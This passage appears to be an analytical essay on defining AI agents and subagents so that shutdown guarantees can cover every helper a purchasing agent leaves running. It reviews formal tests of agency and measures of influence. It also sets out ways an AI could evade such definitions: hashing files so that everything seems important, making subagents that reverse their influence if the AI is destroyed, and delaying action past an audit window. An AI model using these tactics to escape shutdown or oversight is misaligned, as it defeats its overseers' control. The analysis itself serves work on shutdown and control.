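Three working definitions from people who build agent systems would exclude the nightly script. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that perceives, keeps track of its situation, decides, acts and adjusts to the results in pursuit of a task. This excludes fixed scripts and single calls to a model. Under the definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a robot on a predefined path is not an agent, because nothing works out its course while it runs. *When Intelligence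 Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including a standing intent and revision in response to feedback. It calls a system that lacks any of these but holds an authorization a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. That category would suit the script, which belongs in the company's records whether or not it is an agent.

These definitions depend on words such as "intent" and "goal", which are hard to define for software. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as work still to be done. One can already measure an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. An administrator could use this to judge how much a helper can do, but not whether it is pursuing a goal.

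### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world in a different way. This test doesn't start from intentions. A profit-maximising firm is an agent because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

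The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it can reach the cheese by going right when the cheese is there or by sliding left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of reaching the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left.

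If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, heading right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so a mouse that knows about the change will head left. Changing the ice can have the same effect. If the cheese were mostly on the right but the mouse slid the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse would do better to aim left.

To detect this kind of response, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variables. Object-level variables describe what happens in one round: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the odds of the cheese being on each side. Moving the mouse by hand in one round changes an object-level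 variable. Making the cheese more likely to be on the left in every round changes a mechanism variable, and if the mouse plays many rounds, it has time to learn about the change.

The procedure for finding decisions then has three steps:

1. Change one variable at a time, hold all the others fixed, and record which variable responds.
2. Where one mechanism responds to another, find out why by cutting variables off from their effects and checking whether the response remains.
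3. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism responds to something for its own sake, and label that something as the decision's utility.

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse would still respond to the cheese if getting it had no further effects, but not if the mouse's choice had no effect on anything. The procedure therefore labels the choice of direction as the decision and getting the cheese as the utility.

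Kenton and colleagues prove that this test gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change any mechanism in a way that agents can respond to. The second would be hard to meet for a company testing its agent's helpers on the evening of a shutdown, but the test is easy to apply as a thought experiment. If the cheapest supplier stops delivering and everybody hears about it, the purchasing agent's copies will switch to another supplier and the courier will ask for another address. The simplest version of the nightly script will keep sending orders to the original supplier.

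### Thermostats and trained models

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by this test it isn't an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it no longer learns. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

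Including how a thing was made in the test seems promising for the nightly script. The purchasing agent would have written a weekly script if the supplier had accepted only weekly orders, so the script and its making together pass the test. This fits the reason for wanting to stop the script, which is that it continues something the agent set out to do. But the agent would also have worded its emails and contracts differently if their effects had been different, so nearly everything it produced on purpose would pass too.

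The negotiating model is harder to classify. Its weights no longer change, so it looks like a trained policy that has stopped learning. If that disqualifies it, the purchasing agent and its copies aren't agents either, since they also run on fixed weights. But Kenton and colleagues observe that one can easily tell a human, in ordinary language, that actions now have different consequences. One can also tell a language model this in its prompt. The negotiating model will probably stop making threats if it is told that this supplier raises its prices whenever a buyer threatens to leave.

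*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. In the paper's comparison, a thermostat has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt, a robotic gripper can adapt by updating its settings, and a human can reconsider a whole strategy. A language model adapts through the text in its context, while its weights stay the same. The paper also rates a language model's representation of outcomes as only an association between prompts and responses, which is hard to reconcile with AI agents having coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

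Whether the negotiating model is an agent depends on what counts as its policy. The policy could be the function that turns any text into a next message, which never changes, or the way the model deals with this particular supplier, which changes with the prompt. The second reading is better for a shutdown guarantee because it picks out the conversation rather than the underlying model. Including how the model was made would have the opposite effect, because the test would then treat another firm's training process as part of the agent, even though the purchasing agent made only the prompt.

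### Sorting the variables

Ryan Carey, who later wrote *Human Control* with Tom Everitt, raised this problem in general terms in a comment on zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. The definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with those labels. One has to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

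Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on the division but replied that a repeated game provides one. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt hoped to distinguish "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. A human would be one, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. He also said that the work's main value was conceptual and that it mattered little whether anyone could run the procedure efficiently.

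Repetition helps with the nightly script, which does the same job in every round, but a negotiation may happen only once. Another commenter on *Discovering Agents* objected that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event. One email can change a language model's policy, so the rule the model follows may also change within a round.

Even after somebody has sorted the variables, the result depends on which ones the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, the blueprint it was built from, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are its utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision, and without the readings, the utility is to get a particular kind of thermometer. Similarly, an administrator whose model includes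 the writing of the nightly script will find that the script resulted from a decision by the purchasing agent. An administrator who models only the script and the deliveries may label the script's order as the decision. Both have found something worth stopping, but only the first can trace the order back to the purchasing agent.

The procedure can also miscount agents. When a human and a robot pursue the same utility, it merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to fix in later work. It would merge the three buyers too, which might suit a principal who wanted one shutdown button for all of them. But if the head of purchasing wanted exactly the same purchases, that single agent would include the head as well.

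It can also find more than one agent inside a single system. In a common training design, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, because the actor aims for high ratings and the critic for accurate ones, while a coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. The purchasing agent's internal search could also be modeled as one agent or two if one trained part proposed plans and another scored them. In reply to another reader, zac_kenton expected that merging variables would not change whether a model contains any agents, but could change how many.

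### Scores for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise an objection similar to Carey's. Essentially the same causal model of a mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The paper's new measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, needs only ordinary variables. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

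In their example, a mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can predict a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score for these predictions is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, or 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0 if the mouse moved at random and 0.69 if it always went to the cheese. It would also be 0.69 if the mouse always ran away from the cheese, because the measure treats pursuing a goal and avoiding it the same.

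By this measure, the simplest nightly script does very well. Suppose the goal is to get more filters, and each night the script can either order or not. It always orders, which is the best action, so it scores 0.69 a night. A language model that ordered on 80% of nights would score 0.19. The maximum score is higher for decisions with more options. A model that always chose the best of 1,000 possible replies would score ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per reply, about as much as the script scores in ten nights.

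The measure therefore detects a helper that the causal test misses. It also gives a high score to an ordinary thermostat, if the goal is a steady temperature. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on which variables one measures. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so they see little point in measuring a language model against the text it produces. Measuring the negotiating model against the price of filters would make more sense. But if its real aim were something unmeasured, such as keeping the supplier talking, its score could be misleadingly low. They say the measure shows what evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't establish that a system has no goals.

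A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random replies would save the company 2 on a purchase, the negotiating model could save 10 by fully using its abilities, and it actually saves 8. Its goal-directedness is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75. A weaker model that could save at most 5, and saves 5, would score 1.

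Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the models had to measure blocks with an imprecise tool and build the tallest tower they could from two of them. They took fewer measurements than when their only task was to measure a block, although they knew more measurements would improve their estimates. Most weren't fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

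This does little to settle whether the negotiating model has to stop, since a model that negotiates half-heartedly is still negotiating. In another test, which is more relevant to shutdown, a model builds a tower, the tower falls down, and the model can either give up or start again. A helper that starts again in this test is more likely to look for a new supplier after the company has closed its account with the old one.

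*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether information about an agent's goal could be read from its internal activity, as well as how its behaviour held up when its environment changed. The property company could examine the internal activity of a model it ran itself, but probably not that of a negotiating model on another firm's servers.

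### Agent or device?

An earlier test also relies on prediction, but it compares the assumption of a goal with a more serious rival than random guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider two ways to explain what a system has done. As a device, it follows a rule that links each input to an output. As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. They give each explanation a 50% chance at the start and update with Bayes' rule:

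P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible devices. A falling stone is classified as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room at 20°" are about equally simple.

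Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react to the square in front of it and to its last move. Under the agent explanation, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another was classified as an agent only when the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

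This test and the causal one can give different results for trained models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, includes a network that chooses moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a very long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" predicts its moves in a few words. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that the agent description suits it, while Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent only together with its training. The negotiating model and the copies are similar cases.

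The comparison is also useful for shutdown because it can detect a system that the causal test misses. An agent that knew about the causal test could ask a capable model what to do in each of a million situations, save the answers in a table, and leave the table running. The table wouldn't adapt to anything new, so it wouldn't count as an agent by itself under that test. But a million sensible answers are much easier to predict from a goal than one by one, so the table would still look like an agent under Orseau and colleagues' comparison.

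Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the test. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that assuming a goal can't shorten the description. The test also considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe.

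The nightly script illustrates the first objection. Suppose the simplest version has placed an order on each of 30 nights. If we apply the formulas from the balloon experiment to a system with two options and nothing to react to, this record has a probability of 1/31 under both explanations, so the chance that the script is an agent stays at 50%.

Suppose the version that orders only when stock is low ordered on 15 nights and held off on the other 15. The device explanation has to learn separate rules for low and full stock, so it gives this record a probability of 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. An agent whose goal is to keep the storeroom neither empty nor overfull would behave this way with probability 1/31. If that is the only goal we consider, the probability that the script is an agent is about 89%, even though it only responds to the stock level as a thermostat responds to temperature.

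The second objection would apply to a standing order that a clerk set up years ago and that happens to suit the company perfectly. The test is also difficult to apply in practice, because it requires a record of behaviour and the nightly script has not yet run on the evening of the shutdown.

### News that arrives after the shutdown

In 2016, Armstrong suggested identifying subagents by how they process information. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals the rest. Clippy is about to go to sleep and can program a simple robot to open a door. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, an announcement will reveal where the paperclip is. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that can use the announcement succeeds 100%. The difference indicates how much the robot does that Clippy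 couldn't have done in advance.

The same comparison applies to the nightly script. Suppose five suppliers publish new prices at midnight, after the purchasing agent has shut down, and each is equally likely to be the cheapest. A script with one fixed supplier gets the best price 20% of the time, while a script that compares all five gets it every time. A language model could also use news that nobody planned for, such as a strike at a port.

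Armstrong then added a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing. A robot with neither must talk its way past the guard, which takes far more information processing. Armstrong proposed building a scale from such cases, with prepared actions at the bottom and a robot under Clippy's full control at the top.

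The bomb also shows a weakness in the measure, because a helper with enough power needs very little information. The simplest script scores lowest, but if it can spend the whole budget, it will buy filters as surely as a clever negotiator, though at a worse price. Armstrong thought the idea would probably fail without something more.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also looks for agency in how a system processes information. It argues that inferring agency only from outward behaviour means treating the behaviour itself as agency, though behaviour can be a misleading guide to what is happening inside the system.

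Armstrong's other definition, in *The subagent problem is really hard*, requires agents to be reactive as well as able to plan, meaning that they counteract events that would otherwise have large effects. A meteor heading for Earth would normally change the future a great deal, but a capable agent on Earth would divert it, and the future would change little. An auditor could look for helpers in the same way. If a supplier goes bankrupt and the filters keep arriving, something has probably counteracted the effects of the bankruptcy.

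A helper built to fail this test can still be active. If auditors test for reactions by closing supplier accounts, the helper could ignore the closures but still haggle over prices and find new delivery addresses, or it could wait a month before reacting.

Armstrong also noticed a subtler gap. Suppose an alien agent on an asteroid will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. An AI that avoided creating subagents would then cause the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. A broker who has agreed to start buying filters once the company's own buyers stop operating would have much the same effect. On the night of the shutdown, an auditor would find no helper at work, and the broker would start buying because there was none.

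### The tests and the five helpers

These tests identify whether a helper is an agent, but not whose work it is doing. The supplier's sales bot adapts to changed circumstances, pursues a goal and uses the latest news, so it would pass whenever the negotiating model did. The AI agents that adopted one another's goals in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have counted as agents both before and after they did so, and an administrator who tested them for agency would not have learned which ones had joined the attack.

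The table applies the tests to the purchasing agent's five helpers. It assumes that the script always places the same order, and that the internal search runs on a rented server, uses data from before the shutdown and can place orders itself. Each helper's work on the purchase should therefore stop. A ✗ marks a result that would miss a helper or cover too much. The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues has no errors here, but only because filter purchases were already chosen as the goal to measure.

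| Test | Copies | Nightly script | Negotiating model | Courier | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop of perception, action and feedback (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*) | Agents | Not an agent ✗ | Agent | Agent | Not an agent ✗ |
| Would change its policy (Kenton and colleagues), helper alone | One agent, if they share a goal | Not an agent ✗ | Depends on what counts as its policy | Agent | Not an agent ✗ |
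| The same test, including how the helper was made | Agents | Agent | Agent, but includes the firm that trained it ✗ | Agent | Agent |
| Goal-directedness score (MacDermott and colleagues) | High | High | High | High | High |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Agents | Undecided ✗ | Agent | Agent | Borderline, since its scoring rule is also its goal ✗ |
| Use of later news (Armstrong) | High | None ✗ | High | High | None ✗ |
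| Reacts and plans (Armstrong) | Agents, unless built not to react | Does neither ✗ | Agent, unless built not to react | Agent | Plans but doesn't react ✗ |

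## Definitions by influence on the future

The nightly script will buy filters tonight, but most tests of agency miss it because it decides almost nothing. An administrator could instead ask how much the future depends on each thing, whether or not it is an agent, as Armstrong suggested in a 2015 post, *Detecting agents and subagents*.

Armstrong argues that somebody could hide an agent in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet, and that it would be hard even to define what to look for. An agent with a large effect on the world is much easier to notice. In Armstrong's example, somebody has just switched on a superintelligent AI, and the AI is the most useful thing to know about for predicting the future. Armstrong therefore defines the agent as the part of the world's state at that moment that would be most valuable to know about, or to change if that were possible.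 This definition may sometimes pick out something that isn't an agent, but whatever it picks out must be very important.

Something can be useful to know about but not to change, or the reverse. If the purchasing agent's log has an entry about the nightly script, reading the entry is useful, but deleting it won't cancel any orders. An administrator who is already certain that the script will run learns nothing from being told again, but gains a lot by switching it off. Formally, a variable has value of information if a decision-maker could do better by observing it before deciding (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021, *Agent Incentives*). It has value of control if the decision-maker could do better by choosing how it behaves (from the survey *Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). Control matters more for shutdown, though an administrator has to find a script before switching it off.

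### An observer with no favourite goal

The value of information depends on who wants it. Armstrong's observer is an agent that only gathers resources, and another post, *resource gathering and precorriged agents*, explains how such an agent could work. Suppose an agent will learn something from a distant galaxy that it can't affect. The news has a 50% chance of making every paperclip worth 1 to the agent and a 50% chance of making every paperclip worth −1. Making 100 paperclips today has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so the agent has no reason to make them. It collects machinery and energy instead, because they will be useful whether it ends up making paperclips or destroying them.

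This agent would still care too much about power over paperclips in particular, such as chairing a committee that decides how many there should be. Armstrong therefore gives it a wide range of possible goals, each exactly as likely as its opposite.

A passive version of this observer receives a full description of the moment and can pass only a small part of it to an active copy of itself. The part it passes on is what matters most. Nearly all other agents use up resources that the observer wants, so it would almost certainly report the existence of a rival. Alternatively, the observer could alter a few details of the world, and its choices would show which details are important.

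The property company doesn't need such a neutral observer because it knows what it wants to prevent, so it can judge importance by filter purchases alone. This makes the question much easier to answer but also narrower. For instance, the weekly stock report to suppliers would score zero even if it was the reason for the shutdown.

### When importance moves

Armstrong tracks importance over time to detect subagents. Importance builds as the AI's creation approaches and peaks when somebody switches the AI on, or when the AI escapes if it was confined. If the AI's importance later drops suddenly, the AI has either failed or created a subagent. A jump in importance from one place to another suggests a subagent.

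On the purchasing agent's first day, the supply of filters depends mainly on the agent. Once it saves the nightly script, that night's supply depends mainly on an entry in the scheduler. Importance also shifts away from the agent when it gives a courier the company card or signs a year's contract with a supplier, though it created neither the courier nor the supplier. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong accepts that the method detects influential decisions in general, and that creating a subagent is only one kind. This breadth helps a shutdown guarantee, which might otherwise not cover the contract.

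The method can also show whether the maker still controls what it made. If it does, changing the maker's goal is still very valuable. If somebody changed the purchasing agent's goal from 10,000 filters to none, the agent would call off its copies and delete its script, as long as it could still reach them. If it had saved the script on a server and lost the password, the orders would continue whatever its goal was. Shutting the agent down likewise ends its control over everything it made.

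Researchers have measured a similar quantity in language models, called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, in bits. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested agents that had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't.) An auditor could watch for a similar jump when a helper gets into the company's accounts. However, Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence through other agents, such as the purchasing agent's influence through the courier and the negotiating model.

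### Comparing an AI with other agents

Armstrong returned to the subject in September 2015 in *agents detecting agents counterfactual versus influence*, where he asked how much knowing whether the AI had been switched on would help to predict the future. If the AI had left influential subagents behind, that knowledge would help a great deal even after the AI itself had stopped.

The observer in this post is an expansionist agent, which tries to fill as much of the universe as it can reach with something such as paperclips. A hidden agent within its reach would eventually attract its attention or hamper its plans, unless it hid so deeply that it had no visible effect on those plans. Armstrong reasons that if the expansionist would find an AI unimportant, the AI almost certainly is unimportant. This test doesn't require building the expansionist, only working out what it would find.

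The post also suggests a way to score importance. Take a quantity v that the observer cares about and an event W, and compare two expected values:

E(v | W) and E(v | ¬W)

These are the expected values if W happens and if it doesn't. The difference between them means little on its own, so Armstrong compares it with the effects of other agents, which people can give examples of even if they may be unable to define an agent. Switching on the AI should have far less effect than switching on an unrestrained agent that maximises v. It could also be compared with a weak maximiser that people can easily thwart, or with the birth or death of one human. Any single v might miss something, so Armstrong would repeat the comparison for a very broad class of quantities and could use the largest result.

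Armstrong called the post "somewhat underdeveloped", and its versions draw on eleven assumptions, including that the AI's code can refer to all these imagined agents. The human comparison is also a loose limit, because if one clerk orders all of a company's filters, an AI no more important than that clerk could still do all the buying.

### A dull script and an idle copy

To apply Armstrong's comparison to the purchasing agent's helpers, suppose that four helpers are still running after the stop order. The probabilities here are invented. The nightly script has a 95% chance of buying filters tonight. One copy is still talking to suppliers and has a 40% chance of buying them. The negotiating model has a 20% chance of closing a deal. The other copy is waiting for instructions from the original, which will never come, and has a 5% chance of buying filters anyway.

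If these chances are independent and nobody else is buying, the chance of at least one purchase is 1 − 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 97.7%. With the script halted, it falls to 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 54.4%, a drop of 43 percentage points. The table gives the same comparison for the other helpers.

| Helper | Chance of a purchase if only this helper runs | Drop in the chance if only this helper is halted |
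|---|---|---|
| Nightly script | 95% | 43 points |
| Busy copy | 40% | 1.5 points |
| Negotiating model | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Idle copy | 5% | 0.1 points |

A script of a few lines scores far higher than an idle copy that could run the entire purchase. Empowerment would reverse the ranking. In a predictable environment, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures it can bring about (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). If the idle copy could place any one of 1,024 orders, it would have log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The script always places the same order, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But empowerment measures what an agent could influence, not what it will do, and the paper shows that it can be high even when the things the agent can influence don't matter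 to anyone's goals.

The script's high score is useful when the goal is to stop tonight's purchases. An administrator with time to halt only one helper before midnight should halt the script, because even halting the other three would leave a 95% chance of a purchase. A test that ranked the clever copy first would lead the administrator to halt the wrong helper.

The idle copy's low score is less reassuring over a longer period. If the copy has an independent 5% chance of buying filters each night, the chance that it buys them within 30 nights is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. A supplier's email might also set it to work, and it could then find ways to buy that nobody had considered. A definition by influence therefore has to state a period, and a short one would exempt a helper that waits until the period is over to act.

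One commenter objected that Armstrong's definition really defines powerful things. The commenter preferred to measure agency by how far good models of a system predict its behaviour in terms of its broad effects on the world, and to measure power separately, as the size of a system's effects on whatever it is part of. A chess program would have high agency while connected to a game and low agency otherwise, much like the idle copy.

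The company's bank shows why the objection matters. If the bank refused every payment, the chance of a purchase would fall from 97.7% to zero, a bigger drop than for any helper, but nobody would call the bank a subagent. One difference is that if the purchasing agent had never run, the bank would still have mattered, because a clerk would have bought filters through it, whereas the script would never have existed. Measuring influence tonight doesn't reveal this difference, so a definition of subagents must also account for where a thing came from.

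### Ways to defeat the definition

An AI under a restriction based on importance would have reason to make it hard to tell which things are important. Armstrong's example is an AI that runs a cryptographic hash function over the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and bases its behaviour on the output. Such a function turns any input into a short string that changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes, so every atom would become very important. The purchasing agent could do the same with the files on the company's server, so that correcting a comma in the payroll might cause or prevent a purchase.

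Armstrong replies that the atoms matter only because the agent is there, so they would stop mattering if we imagined it gone. This distinguishes the payroll files from the nightly script if the agent disappears tonight, because nothing would hash the files but the script would still buy filters. It doesn't distinguish them if we imagine that the agent never existed, because the script would lose its importance too. The reply also requires knowing which thing to remove. An investigator who hadn't identified the agent would have to remove one candidate after another until the files stopped mattering.

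The AI could also spread importance over many independent subagents. Armstrong proposes looking for importance that is at first strong and centralized, then becomes dispersed. This might reveal when the AI created its subagents, but it wouldn't identify all of them.

Backups make this harder, because halting one helper may change almost nothing. In the illustration, adding a second identical script would reduce each script's score from 43 points to about 2. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in an election won by 11 votes to 0, where no single vote made a difference. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before this cause would make a difference. Five voters would have to switch sides before another vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is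 1/6. If ten scripts were all certain to order filters tonight, each script's degree of responsibility for the company buying any would be 1/10.

This still misses a backup that hasn't acted. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Those values make sense for explaining why the bottle broke, but a shutdown also has to stop backups. A script that orders only when another script fails has no responsibility for tonight's purchase, yet it will buy the filters if somebody halts the other script.

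Jaineet Shah (2026) encounters a related problem in *Causal Agent Replay*, which tries to identify the step that made a language-model agent fail. The method reruns the agent many times from a given step and records how often it fails again. When a failure requires two bad steps together, testing them one at a time can put the full blame on each or no blame on either. The method therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average what each step adds to every combination of the others. In a test with a known answer, the two steps that caused the failure received 0.44 and 0.45, and a step that played no part received about 0. But the demonstrations used simulated tools, and the property company can't rerun its evening with real suppliers.

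A guarantee can use the helpers' combined influence without working out how much each one contributed. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) treats causal connections as wires and measures the effect of cutting a whole set of them at once. The company could similarly compare what happens when all the helpers run with what happens when all of them are halted, and the result wouldn't depend on how the agent had divided the work among them.

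The result would depend on whether the list of helpers was complete. *CAIR*, by Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, uses counterfactuals to rank the agents in a team by their influence on its final output, but no one can rank a helper they don't know about. If the company left the nightly script off its list, the script would run in both halves of the comparison. The chance of a purchase would be 97.7% with the listed helpers running and 95% with them halted. The small difference would make the listed helpers look almost harmless, while the 95% would show that something was still buying filters.

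Armstrong described a subtler way around such rules in 2016. Suppose a rule requires that an AI would have little influence if it stopped. The AI then has a reason to create powerful subagents that carefully reverse their earlier influence if anybody destroys it. The subagents can do whatever the AI likes while it runs, and their reversal keeps the measured influence low if it stops. Armstrong offered no specific answer to this problem.

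The helpers would cancel the orders and return the filters, as the head of purchasing would seem to want, but they would have to be active after the shutdown to do so. They might send back filters that the buildings need, and the head of purchasing would have no button to stop them. Counting all their actions after the stop order, including cancellations and returns, would expose these helpers, but it would also count useful cleanup that people may want from a shutdown routine.

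Armstrong thought the definition was underspecified but not easy to defeat, because an AI that will have a large impact can hardly prevent the moment of its creation from being informative. That is a fair point about a superintelligence, but a purchasing agent starts up among thousands of ordinary programs, so its creation may not stand out.

### No subagents or no influential subagents

If designers can't define a subagent, they can't directly forbid an AI to create one. Armstrong points out that they can still try to limit influence, which allows subagents to exist as long as they don't have much effect. (Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the same idea to limit an AI's total impact on the world.) For the purchasing agent, a guarantee of this kind could promise that:

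P(purchase within T | helpers keep running) − P(purchase within T | all helpers halted) ≤ ε

Here T is a period after the stop order, such as 30 days, and ε is a small probability, such as 1%. In the illustration, the difference for the first night alone is 97.7 percentage points, so the company would have a lot to stop.

It wouldn't have to stop everything, though. The rented server could finish ranking plans that nobody will read. The idle copy could stay on to answer questions about the day's purchases if the company removed every way for it to place an order or get somebody else to place one. The courier with a company card and the broker who starts buying when other buyers stop would both count, without anyone having to decide whether either is a subagent.

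The promise covers only the outcome and period it specifies. The helpers could still damage relations with suppliers, or buy filters on the thirty-first day. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities, which is much easier to do for the script than for a copy that might think of something new.

Armstrong warned that a limit on influence could fail, because if an AI finds a gap in its designers' definition of low influence, its subagents will still be there to exploit that gap. Armstrong thought the most promising approach was to give the AI a motive to make itself undetectable in the future. The AI would then have to erase every trace of its existence, presumably including its subagents. This would be a bad choice for the property company, because those traces include the records of which orders the agent placed and whom it hired.

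A gap in the definition would also do more harm with some leftovers than with others. If the company wrongly leaves the script running, it gets 200 filters a night until somebody notices. A copy left running can look for new suppliers, start more copies and recruit people. The company loses very little by ending an idle copy, so it makes sense to end it even when its measured influence is close to zero, and to reserve the influence test for things the company would lose a lot by stopping.

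## Definitions by origin, authority and control in laws and developers' rules

To limit the influence of the helpers an agent leaves behind, someone has to estimate what each would do if it kept running, but an auditor or a court would rather look up facts. Three kinds of fact about a helper are often recorded: its origin (which model or program it came from), its authority (who gave it credentials, money or permission), and its control (who can switch it off). A definition based on these facts can include the nightly script without deciding whether a script is an agent. The purchasing agent wrote the file, the orders go through the company's supplier account, and any administrator with access to the scheduler can delete the entry. Legislators have used the same kinds of fact, though they had much larger systems in mind.

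### Derivatives under a developer's control

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, contains a definition of shutting down an AI model. The state's governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required a developer to have a way of promptly carrying out a "full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model, which at first meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A full shutdown was the "cessation of operation" of three things:

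1. the training of a covered model
2. a covered model that the developer controls
3. "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer"

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies that had been trained further (fine-tuned). Apart from training runs, something had to stop only if it came from the model and the developer controlled it.

Under the bill, an unmodified copy therefore had to stop whether or not it counted as the same agent as the original. The category of copies combined with other software would have covered most agents running on a covered model, because an AI agent normally consists of a model and a program that lets it use tools.

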